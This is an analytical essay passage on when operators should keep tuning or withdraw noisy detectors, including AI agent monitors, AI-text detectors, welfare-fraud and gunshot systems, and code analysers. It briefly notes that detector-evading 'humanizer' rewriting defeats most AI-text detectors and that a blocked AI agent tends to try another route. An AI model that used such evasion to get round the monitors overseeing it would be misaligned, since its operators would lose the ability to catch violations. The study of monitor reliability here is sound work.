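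The stopping point depends on the assumed chance and value of success. A uniform prior gives the first round a 50% chance, which may be too optimistic. If the operator's experience with other overseers suggests 20%, one reasonable formula is 1 / (n + 5), and the operator should stop after three failures. If success were worth $1.5 million, the original formula would justify continuing after more than 70 failures. The operator therefore needs to estimate the value of success before it knows how many rounds it will want to justify.

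That value should also be the gain over the best alternative. If a simple rule-based check could give the operator $90,000 of the benefit at almost no cost, successful tuning would add only $60,000. The first round would still be worthwhile, but if it failed, a second would only break even.

The formula also treats all attempts alike. If a failed round shows that the monitor can't see the permissions list, giving it the list is a different kind of attempt and deserves its own estimate, but another rewording of the same instruction does not.

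### When a new model changes the estimate

Suppose a new model comes out after the sixth failure. Failures with the old model may be weaker evidence about the new one. If they are no evidence at all, the operator can reset the count to zero, which makes the next round worth an expected $55,000 and allows up to six more failures.

A full reset often overstates the chance of success. If the old prompts failed because experts disagreed about the rules, a more capable model will face the same disagreement. If they failed because the old model lost track of long sessions, and the new one handles them well, most of the old evidence no longer applies. For cases in between, the operator might count each old failure as half a failure. Six failures then count as three, which raises the estimated chance of success to 20%. The operator can try again but should stop after three more failures.

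Before running a full round, the operator can check how much to reset by testing the best existing prompt on both models and comparing false alarms at the same recall. If the number of false alarms hardly changes, most of the old failures still count.

An operator who reset the count completely with each release, three times a year, could spend $360,000 a year without success and find every round justified. But if each of the last five releases seemed likely to fix the overseer and none did, the operator should expect less from the sixth.

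### The case for persisting

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to let sunk costs affect a decision, because past spending can carry information, affect reputations, or leave people with less money and time for anything else. Economists have traditionally called doing so a fallacy.

The stopping calculation already uses the number of failures, but other information can favour continuing. If a project consists of ten known steps and nine are complete, only one remains. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, propose that sunk-cost bias may have originated as a way to cope with limited memory, because a large past investment could remind someone that the project once looked promising. Their experiment lends this some support. A team that writes down its original reasons doesn't have to rely on past spending as a reminder, and it can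 check whether those reasons still hold.

A failed round may also teach the operator something useful elsewhere. Suppose each round produces labelled cases worth $5,000 to the company's other overseers. The round after the sixth failure is then expected to gain a net $3,750 instead of making a loss, and the round after the seventh is worthwhile too. After eight failures, another round only breaks even. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern argues more broadly that sticking with things may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. He thinks the convincing examples of sunk cost bias are mostly in organisations, where causes such as competition probably matter more than psychology.

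Continuing can also have option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. If a much better model is due next month, dismantling the overseer today could be a mistake. But the operator can often keep that option without paying for more tuning, by suspending the overseer and saving its prompts and labelled cases.

Persisting with a project can protect a person's reputation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who persisted after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. An engineer who keeps working on a failing overseer may therefore be making a sensible career choice that is bad for the company. Persisting can also protect the company's own reputation. If it always abandons projects early,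 developers may refuse to label cases for its next overseer.

Budget limits can make continuing to tune an overseer the best choice available. A team with $20,000 left may have enough for one more round of tuning but not for a replacement that costs $100,000. In that case, the past spending matters because it has reduced the team's options. But the tuning still has to be worth $20,000, and the team's manager may be able to find money for the replacement.

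### What helps people stop

Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to stop people from being influenced by them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had paid for on the same weekend, a $100 trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the less enjoyable trip, apparently because they had paid more for it. The share was about the same among students whose economics course had covered sunk costs as among students who had never studied economics.

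Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five possible remedies for senior executives' tendency to stay committed to failing products. Better information did not greatly reduce this tendency, and neither did asking the executives to commit at launch to decision rules they had written themselves. Bringing in a new decision-maker was more effective.

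The result for self-written rules matters because a stop rule is an obvious remedy for endless tuning. A manager can write a rule that is too lenient, or later decide that it doesn't apply. The experiment leaves open whether a rule would work better if someone else set it and had the authority to enforce it. Clearer information may also help more. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people escalated less after unambiguous evidence that a project was failing. An overseer's results are seldom that clear, especially if few violations have known labels.

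A new decision-maker could help because, in experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people who had not made the original choice didn't show the same bias in judging the evidence. The remedy is still uncertain, though, because *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) repeated and extended Staw's experiment with mixed results. Outsiders can also be influenced by sunk costs. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students still wanted to complete it.

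There is weaker evidence that changing how an organisation holds managers accountable reduces their commitment to failing projects. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques for reducing this commitment. A later team kept its materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, but its first experiment did not reproduce the effects of accountability.

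These experiments are a reason to have someone other than the overseer's builder decide whether to continue. That person needs the number of attempts, the results on fresh cases, the cost of the next round and the value of success. They don't need to know how much the company has already spent, and withholding that figure removes one source of bias. But they should talk to the builder, who may know that the last three failures had a common cause that the team can now fix.

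## Automated detectors that were withdrawn

Operators have switched off many automated detectors, and some left good records of what they tried first. AI-text detectors oversee people's work. The other systems described here looked for flu outbreaks, faulty welfare applications, gunfire and hidden weapons. Their operators also had to choose between another repair and withdrawal, often under public pressure and with incomplete figures.

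### OpenAI's text classifier

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free tool that judged whether AI had written a piece of text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the tool caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

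The reliability of a flag depended on how many of the texts were written by AI. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through the classifier and AI wrote half of them. The classifier flags 130 AI essays and 45 human ones, so its precision is about 74%. If AI wrote only 100 of the essays, the classifier flags 26 of those and 81 human ones. Precision falls to about 24%, which means about three in four flagged students did not use AI.

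OpenAI had already tried the obvious repairs. This was its second public classifier, which it called significantly more reliable than the first on text from recent AI systems. It had also set a strict threshold, and an even stricter one would not have fixed the tool. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the agent monitor, cutting the share of human text falsely flagged from 9% to 1% would have cut the share of AI text caught from 26% to about 5%. If AI had written one essay in ten, most flags would still have been wrong.

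OpenAI was right to withdraw the classifier. A flagged student or teacher couldn't check the result, because a text seldom contains proof of who wrote it. OpenAI had warned people not to use the tool as their main evidence, but it couldn't control what they did with a free public website. It had also released the classifier partly to learn whether such an imperfect tool was useful, so the six months were more like a trial. The withdrawal notice has no figures from those months, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier did better or worse in daily use than in testing. OpenAI said it would instead research provenance techniques, which are ways to establish where a text came from.

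### Universities and Turnitin

Many universities use plagiarism-checking software from Turnitin, which also sells an AI detector. Washington State University cancelled the AI detector in February 2026 and kept the plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) explained the decision to instructors on behalf of the provost's office.

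The university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. Turnitin says its detector wrongly flags 1–2% of human-written papers. In his memo, Davis applied the 1% figure to all the assessments and concluded that the detector had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them by mistake.

This calculation treats every assessment as human-written. If AI had written a fifth of them, the same error rate would give about 1,190 false flags. That correction is fairly small, and the true error rate could easily be higher than 1%, as Davis points out. More seriously, the memo doesn't give the number of correct flags. If the detector catches half of all AI-written work and AI wrote 20% of the assessments, about 14,900 flags would be correct, or 93% of the total. If AI wrote only 2%, about half the flags would be correct. The estimate of 1,485 false flags is roughly the same in both cases,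 so it can't show whether the detector was worth keeping.

Davis also reports that, between 2023 and 2025, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. This is not an error rate either, because the boards found only that a detector result couldn't prove AI use, and some of those students may have used it.

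Some instructors objected to the cancellation. According to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, they pointed out that the university already prohibited accusations based on the detector alone. Some had used a flag only as a reason to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. They also asked what data supported the memo's account of growing distress among students, and why the university had acted mid-semester. The reason given for the timing was that the subscription was up for renewal.

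The objection about misuse is partly right, because a university can enforce a rule against misuse without giving up the tool. But the hearing figures suggest that this rule wasn't working. The university had limited the detector to an advisory role, yet instructors still brought cases with no other evidence, and each of those cases put a student through a hearing. This is a better argument for retirement than the estimated 1,485 false flags, and it would hold even if the detector were usually right.

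Davis adds that human experts can wrongly flag 4% or more of human-written texts, a higher rate than Turnitin claims. An instructor who replaces the detector with personal suspicion could therefore accuse more innocent students. The memo addresses this by ruling that suspicion isn't enough for a finding against a student and urging instructors to redesign their assessments.

The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites published research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language isn't English, as well as the price. In the university's own tests, which it called inconclusive, the detector more than once labelled human writing as 100% AI-generated. Local testing is a good idea, but a few errors don't give an error rate unless the university also reports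 how many texts it tested.

Other universities have also stopped using AI detectors. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), by the British higher education think tank HEPI, lists Curtin University, which stopped in January 2026, and two University of California campuses, which stopped in 2024. Several South African universities told Mashabane (*SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, 2026) that they had discontinued detectors, and one said it had never adopted them.

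Some universities dropped detectors for reasons other than accuracy, so a count of withdrawals overstates how many universities found that the detectors didn't work. *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Southampton declined to renew its whole Turnitin contract in August 2026 because of concerns that the company was training AI on students' work, which Turnitin denies. Newcastle and Westminster have since decided to leave too, amid wider doubts about how the service is adapting to AI, according to Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026). Arcadia University in Pennsylvania let its AI-detection contract lapse over new contract terms, according to its page *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

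### How good the newer detectors are

Waterloo also stated that no product on the market could effectively identify AI-generated text, but this was already doubtful. In the same month, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reported that the commercial detector Pangram could keep false flags to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, they collected about 2,000 human-written passages, from novels to résumés, and had four language models write similar ones. They then tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model, and only Pangram met the 0.5% limit. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the study, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial or personal conflicts of interest.

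Three tests from 2026 help show where the newer detectors succeed and fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used 495 passages that well-known bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists wrote before 2022. It had three AI models write new passages, first imitating a particular author and then answering a plain request on the same topic. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, which 23 versions of AI models rewrote. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) also used abstracts, and the AI versions were run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

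| Test | Human-written texts wrongly flagged | AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 0 of 495; GPTZero 0 of 495; Originality.ai 19 of 495 | 0–1% after a plain request; 10–18% when imitating an author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 1 of 5,000 | Pangram 6.5–79.8%, depending on the AI model |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 0 of 306; GPTZero 0 of 306 | Pangram and GPTZero 96% or more after humanizing |

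The rate of false flags is far below the 9% of OpenAI's classifier. It was also very low among real applicants. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays as AI-written in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, when there should have been none. In the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The team found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others, one of the main complaints about earlier detectors. The company behind GPTZero gave the team free access to the software.

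A detector's flags can be trustworthy even if it misses most AI text, as long as it rarely flags human text. In the test by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram did worst on Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta, missing about 80% of the abstracts it had rewritten. But Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.02% of the human abstracts. If Muse-Glimmer had written one abstract in ten, about 99% of Pangram's flags would still be correct. The sample contained only one false flag, so the true false-flag rate could be as high as 0.11%, in which case about 95% of flags would be correct. But Pangram would be useless for showing that an author had not used AI.

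Its high miss rate on one model also suggests that detectors need regular repair. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the text from 18 of 20 newer versions, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer. Training on examples from the new model fixed this, and the detectors then caught a median of almost 100%.

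Covering every model at once was harder. A single detector trained on all 23 versions missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts. The operator of a text detector therefore has to keep retraining and retesting it, as does the operator of an agent monitor whose agents keep changing. Pangram retired the version in this test at the end of September 2026, so Pangram's current miss rates may be quite different.

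A correct flag may also be weak evidence of misconduct. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the wording of human-written abstracts without giving it the underlying article. Pangram flagged 64% of the results for older abstracts and 80% for recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags were correct, since AI had reworded the text, but many universities allow students to use AI for polishing, and a detector can't tell whether the ideas are the student's own. The request went beyond correcting grammar, so the results may overstate the risk to someone who only uses AI to fix a few mistakes. After humanizing, less than about 4% of the AI-written versions were still flagged. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay could therefore be more likely to face an accusation than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it.

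OpenAI's detector for AI-written text failed because it couldn't distinguish AI writing from human writing well enough. The best newer detectors can do so when the text hasn't been disguised, and some institutions have adopted them while others were abandoning detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno report that one track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review in 2026 after screening with the detector Pangram.

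Whether the universities were right to withdraw their detectors depends partly on their rules. If a university bans all AI writing, it should test the newer products before deciding that detection can't work. If it permits polishing, even a perfect detector of AI wording would flag students who had followed the rules. These tests weaken the case for refusing to consider any replacement, but they don't show that Washington State or Waterloo gave up a good detector, because none of them included Turnitin's.

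### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how an operator can keep revising a detector without fixing its main weakness. Google launched the service in 2008 to predict, from people's searches, the flu levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, would report after a delay. Google revised the model after it underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009.

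The new version then overestimated flu instead. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that its estimate of the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Lazer, a political scientist who studied the service, wrote that it had overestimated the winter peak by 130% and had been overestimating by wide margins for three years. Google reworked the model again in autumn 2013. Lazer and his co-authors evaluated the next season and concluded in their paper's title that the service "still appears sick". Google revised the model again in 2014, this time using CDC data, and stopped publishing its estimates in August 2015.

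Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found two main causes. First, Google had picked, from about 50 million search terms, those that best matched a small number of past flu figures. Some matched by accident, because many things besides flu are more common in winter. Google's engineers removed terms about high-school basketball for this reason, but nobody could be sure of spotting every such term. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. If it started suggesting flu-related searches to people who had typed in a symptom, those searches would increase even if no more people were ill.

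A simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier reports was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, despite the delay in those reports. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. An overestimate by the service one week also made an overestimate the next week more likely. Lazer and colleagues wrote that the service "could have largely healed itself" by using this information to recalibrate, but that it would still have needed continuing evaluation.

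The CDC's figures had been available all along, and comparing each week's estimate with the later report would have taken very little effort. Google instead spent years adjusting a model that didn't use them. Ending the public service was reasonable, because a simpler method was more accurate. But search data still had value, as the combined forecast showed, and Google preserved some of that value by continuing to give the data to researchers building their own flu forecasts.

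### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most operators to repair a detector before relying on it. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find more of the applications with errors. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is an account of the project by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which obtained several versions of the model and data on its results.

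Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and had outside experts review the model. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project from the beginning. It argued that the method was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

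The city first ran the model on old applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. The risk for people with a non-Western nationality was almost double that for people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

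To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in its training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western nationality. It did the opposite for the other applicants. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

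The city had to choose what "fair" meant before it could make this repair. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. By that measure, which the city adopted, the model was biased against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, which looks like a bias against the Dutch. When two groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, a model generally can't equalise all such measures at once. Reweighting also unintentionally widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

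In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

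Lighthouse Reports considers the excess flags easy to fix. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the threshold was probably too low for real applications. The reversed bias was harder to explain, though some of it could have been chance. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a difference of 22% between the sexes would arise about 9% of the time even if the model treated them alike. The pilot's real figures may have given clearer evidence.

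The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink, who made the final decision, was not on the team that had built the model. The City of Amsterdam had said in a public register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and the results gave it no reason to think so. The city stopped the project even though, by its rough estimate, it had spent €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

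The city was clearly right to end live use, because Smart Check had failed at both of its aims and a mistaken investigation can delay payments that people need. It is less clear whether the city should have ended all testing. The city could have raised the threshold and returned the model to shadow mode, which would have shown whether the new bias was real. But even a fair version would have needed to outperform the caseworkers, and the only evidence that it could came from the tests that the pilot had contradicted.

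The decision also returned Amsterdam to a process it knew was biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was the part of the decision he found difficult, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. It had measured the faults of both the old and new methods but tried to correct only the new one.

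### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect sounds that may be gunfire. Software estimates the location, and staff at the company that runs ShotSpotter listen to the recording before they alert the police. Chicago and the company never agreed on how to tell whether an alert was correct, whereas Smart Check's operator could find out whether an application contained an error.

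In August 2021 Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company ShotSpotter had classified as probable gunshots. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after about 9% of them. The inspector general concluded that the data didn't support the claim that ShotSpotter was effective at producing evidence of gun crime.

Critics took this to mean that about nine in ten alerts were false alarms. The company replied that people can fire a gun and leave before officers arrive, without hitting anyone or leaving cartridge cases behind. It cited an accuracy of 97%, from an analysis it had paid for. That analysis relied largely on police departments to report mistakes, and officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether they have missed a gunman or a firework. The true share of correct alerts could therefore be almost anywhere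 between roughly 9% and 97%.

The lower number still matters for deciding whether to keep the system. Most alerts were effective false positives, because officers went to the scene and found nothing they could use. The city could have learned more about accuracy by setting off blanks and fireworks at known times.

Research on ShotSpotter's effects has been mixed. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2024), Topper and Ferrazares compared Chicago police districts before and after they received the system and found that officers reached the scene of serious emergency calls nearly two minutes later once they also had to answer its alerts. Supporters point to shooting victims whom officers found quickly because of an alert when nobody had phoned for help, and a few such cases could outweigh thousands of wasted trips.

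Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending Chicago's contract for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, and the city switched it off in September 2024, although most of the city council wanted to keep it. There was good reason to doubt that ShotSpotter helped to solve crimes, but the evidence on whether it saved lives was much weaker. The decision was defensible, but it depended heavily on how people valued solving crimes and saving lives. The city would have been better placed to decide if it had agreed on a measure of success before installing the microphones.

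Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a system that looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. It kept flagging binders, water bottles and battery packs as weapons. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school switched it off in November after months of testing. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and the superintendent said the system was nowhere near that. CurvePoint, the developer, described the school as a test site rather than a real deployment. The school is getting its money back and still has its walk-through weapons detector, so it had little to lose by stopping.

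### Surveys of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), by Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, examines 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was that the agency itself doubted the system's effectiveness. Protests, press investigations and court cases also contributed to many of the decisions, often in combination.

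That finding is mildly encouraging because it suggests that operators sometimes act on poor results. But many agencies recognized those results only after they had started using the system on the public. Redden and colleagues argue that governments should assess such systems before deployment and keep public registers of them. Amsterdam did both, and its pilot ended after a few months.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) analysed 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. They describe six phases, which can repeat or overlap: discovering a problem, diagnosing its cause, spreading the word, dialogue with the organisation, a decision, and the "death" of the algorithm. In many cases the pressure came from outside the organisation, through journalists, researchers or the people affected.

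Neither survey can show how often bad systems survive, because both include only systems that somebody stopped. They probably also miss many quiet withdrawals, such as a company dropping a code reviewer that its developers had learned to ignore. Operators of most AI overseers can't rely on outside pressure to expose faults. Students can protest against a false accusation, and a welfare applicant can go to a journalist, but an AI agent that a monitor wrongly blocks will usually try something else. Nobody outside the company will see the violations that the monitor misses. The operator has to look for faults itself, as Amsterdam did when it re-examined the applications that Smart Check had flagged and tested its caseworkers for the same faults.

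## Noisy detectors that were repaired or replaced

Some operators have made a noisy detector useful or replaced it with a better one. Their experience is the best evidence against retiring an overseer too early. Some only had to make the detector's messages clearer. Others had to show its findings at a different time, give it better data, or start again with a new detector.

### FindBugs at Google

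From 2006, Google tried to get its engineers to use FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for patterns that often indicate a bug. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three attempts, all of which failed.

At first, Google ran FindBugs every night over all its Java code and listed the warnings on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but engineers rarely opened the dashboard because it wasn't part of their normal work and it mixed old warnings with new ones.

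The team then sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of those reviewed), but fixed only 640 (16%). Many of the warnings were correct, but engineers didn't think the bugs were worth fixing. The code was already in use, and testing and review had probably removed most of the serious bugs.

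In the third attempt, FindBugs warnings appeared as comments during code review. Developers could hide false alarms and filter the comments by confidence. Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its code review tool. Too many of the comments had led to no useful action, so developers had lost confidence in them, and because developers set their own filters, colleagues saw different warnings about the same code. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014 only 35 developers were still running FindBugs, 20 of them just once that year.

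All three attempts changed how warnings reached engineers, but did much less to change which warnings they received. Code review was a good place to show warnings, since Google's next system succeeded there, but the trivial ones still weren't worth reading.

### Tricorder

Google replaced FindBugs with checks in the compiler and in code review. The most reliable checks run in the compiler. They stop the code from compiling until the developer fixes the problem, so Google allows them no effective false positives. Less certain findings appear as code review comments, through a system called Tricorder.

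Timing made a large difference to how developers judged errors. In a Google survey, developers who had met an error while compiling new code considered 74% of the errors real problems. Those who had received a correction for the same kind of error in existing code considered only 21% real problems. Part of the gap exists because the worst errors seldom last long enough to reach existing code. An AI overseer's findings are also often less useful when they arrive late.

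A check has to meet four criteria before it can appear in code review:

- Any engineer can understand it.
- It is clear how to fix the problem.
- Fewer than 10% of its findings are effective false positives.
- The problem could significantly affect the quality of the code.

The team tests a new check on existing code and examines a sample of the results by hand. Once the check is live, developers can click "Not useful" on a finding, reviewers can click "Please fix", and authors can apply a suggested correction. Sadowski and colleagues combine these clicks into one figure:

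not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

In 2015 the team put an analyser (a group of related checks) on probation if its rate reached 10%, and could switch it off at once if the rate exceeded 25%. By 2018 the team was disabling any analyser above 10% until its author improved it. It rarely had to disable an analyser permanently.

The rate leaves out findings that developers ignore, although an ignored finding is an effective false positive. Early on, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day and received 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the findings were on unchanged lines, which reviewers don't see by default, but Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone had read. Google later put Tricorder's overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%. Its click counts for 2018 give almost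 the same number, so this figure probably leaves out ignored findings too. Comparing it with the 47% of comments from OpenAI's code reviewer that led to no code change would be unfair.

The rate is still a good warning sign. One analyser that checks code documentation for errors began on probation, and its author brought the rate below 10%. Then a new bug made "Not useful" clicks jump in the 24th week of 2014. The author found the cause from the click logs and the complaints attached, and released a fix nine weeks later.

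Some complaints led to removal instead. Developers at Google could at first hide the results of any style checker they disliked. When Google took this option away, they complained, and the team investigated. It found that the checker for C++ was also running on files in another language, Objective-C, and fixed this. The checker for HTML, the language of web pages, was wrong so often that the team switched it off. Nobody had reported either problem while developers could hide the results.

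### A message that developers misread

The clearest example of a check repaired by rewording its message alone is one that Google added in 2014. It flagged code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function recognised only the placeholder "%s" and the developers had used other kinds. The team stated in the message that the function accepts only "%s", and the complaints stopped.

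The team had examined the complaints and knew that each came from the same misunderstanding, so developers had probably not just stopped reading the messages. For another of Google's analysers, 75% of the bug reports also came from people misreading the message, and better wording or a link to documentation resolved those reports.

Rewording the message helped readers recognise correct findings without changing what the check flagged. Rewriting an overseer's prompt to make it more accurate is much harder. An operator can tell which change is needed by examining a sample of disputed findings. If most are correct, the overseer may only need to explain them better, for instance by stating the rule that the code breaks. But this instruction may also change which cases a language model reports, so the operator should compare the model's findings before and after adding it.

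### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Andrew Wong, tested the model independently in 2021. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients but identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed (MedCity News, 2021). The 7% is the more damaging result, because an alert adds little when doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis.

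Epic's own tests had given better results, partly because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. The Michigan team considered these codes too imprecise, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that the patient data may have encoded doctors' own suspicions. For example, the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside test results from 47% to 83% on the same pairwise measure. The lowest came from a test that counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis.

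Hospitals could not have fixed this by adjusting the alarm threshold, because the scores did not distinguish well between patients with and without sepsis. In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses a different type of model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

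*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version ranked pairs of patients correctly 82–92% of the time, against 65–84% for the old one. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. When the new version correctly predicted sepsis, its warning typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising the condition, depending on the hospital.

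Results for the new version varied a good deal between hospitals. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | False positive rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 3.5 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 5 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 10 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 15 |

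Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet precision was lower at Michigan because the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it there. Michigan treats more complicated cases, and the model seems to be better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive. So an operator can't assume a repair that worked elsewhere will work as well on its own cases.

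The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood test that the model needs. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%.

This was a real repair, but it took a new model, new training data and a different definition of the problem. Most alerts are still false, and the study didn't measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

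### Suspension as a middle course

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version's alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as dataset shift, in which a model is used on patients unlike those in its training data. COVID-19 had changed what a fever was likely to indicate.

The hospital acted within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts also rose across the hospitals it covered, by 43% from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining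 patients were sicker.

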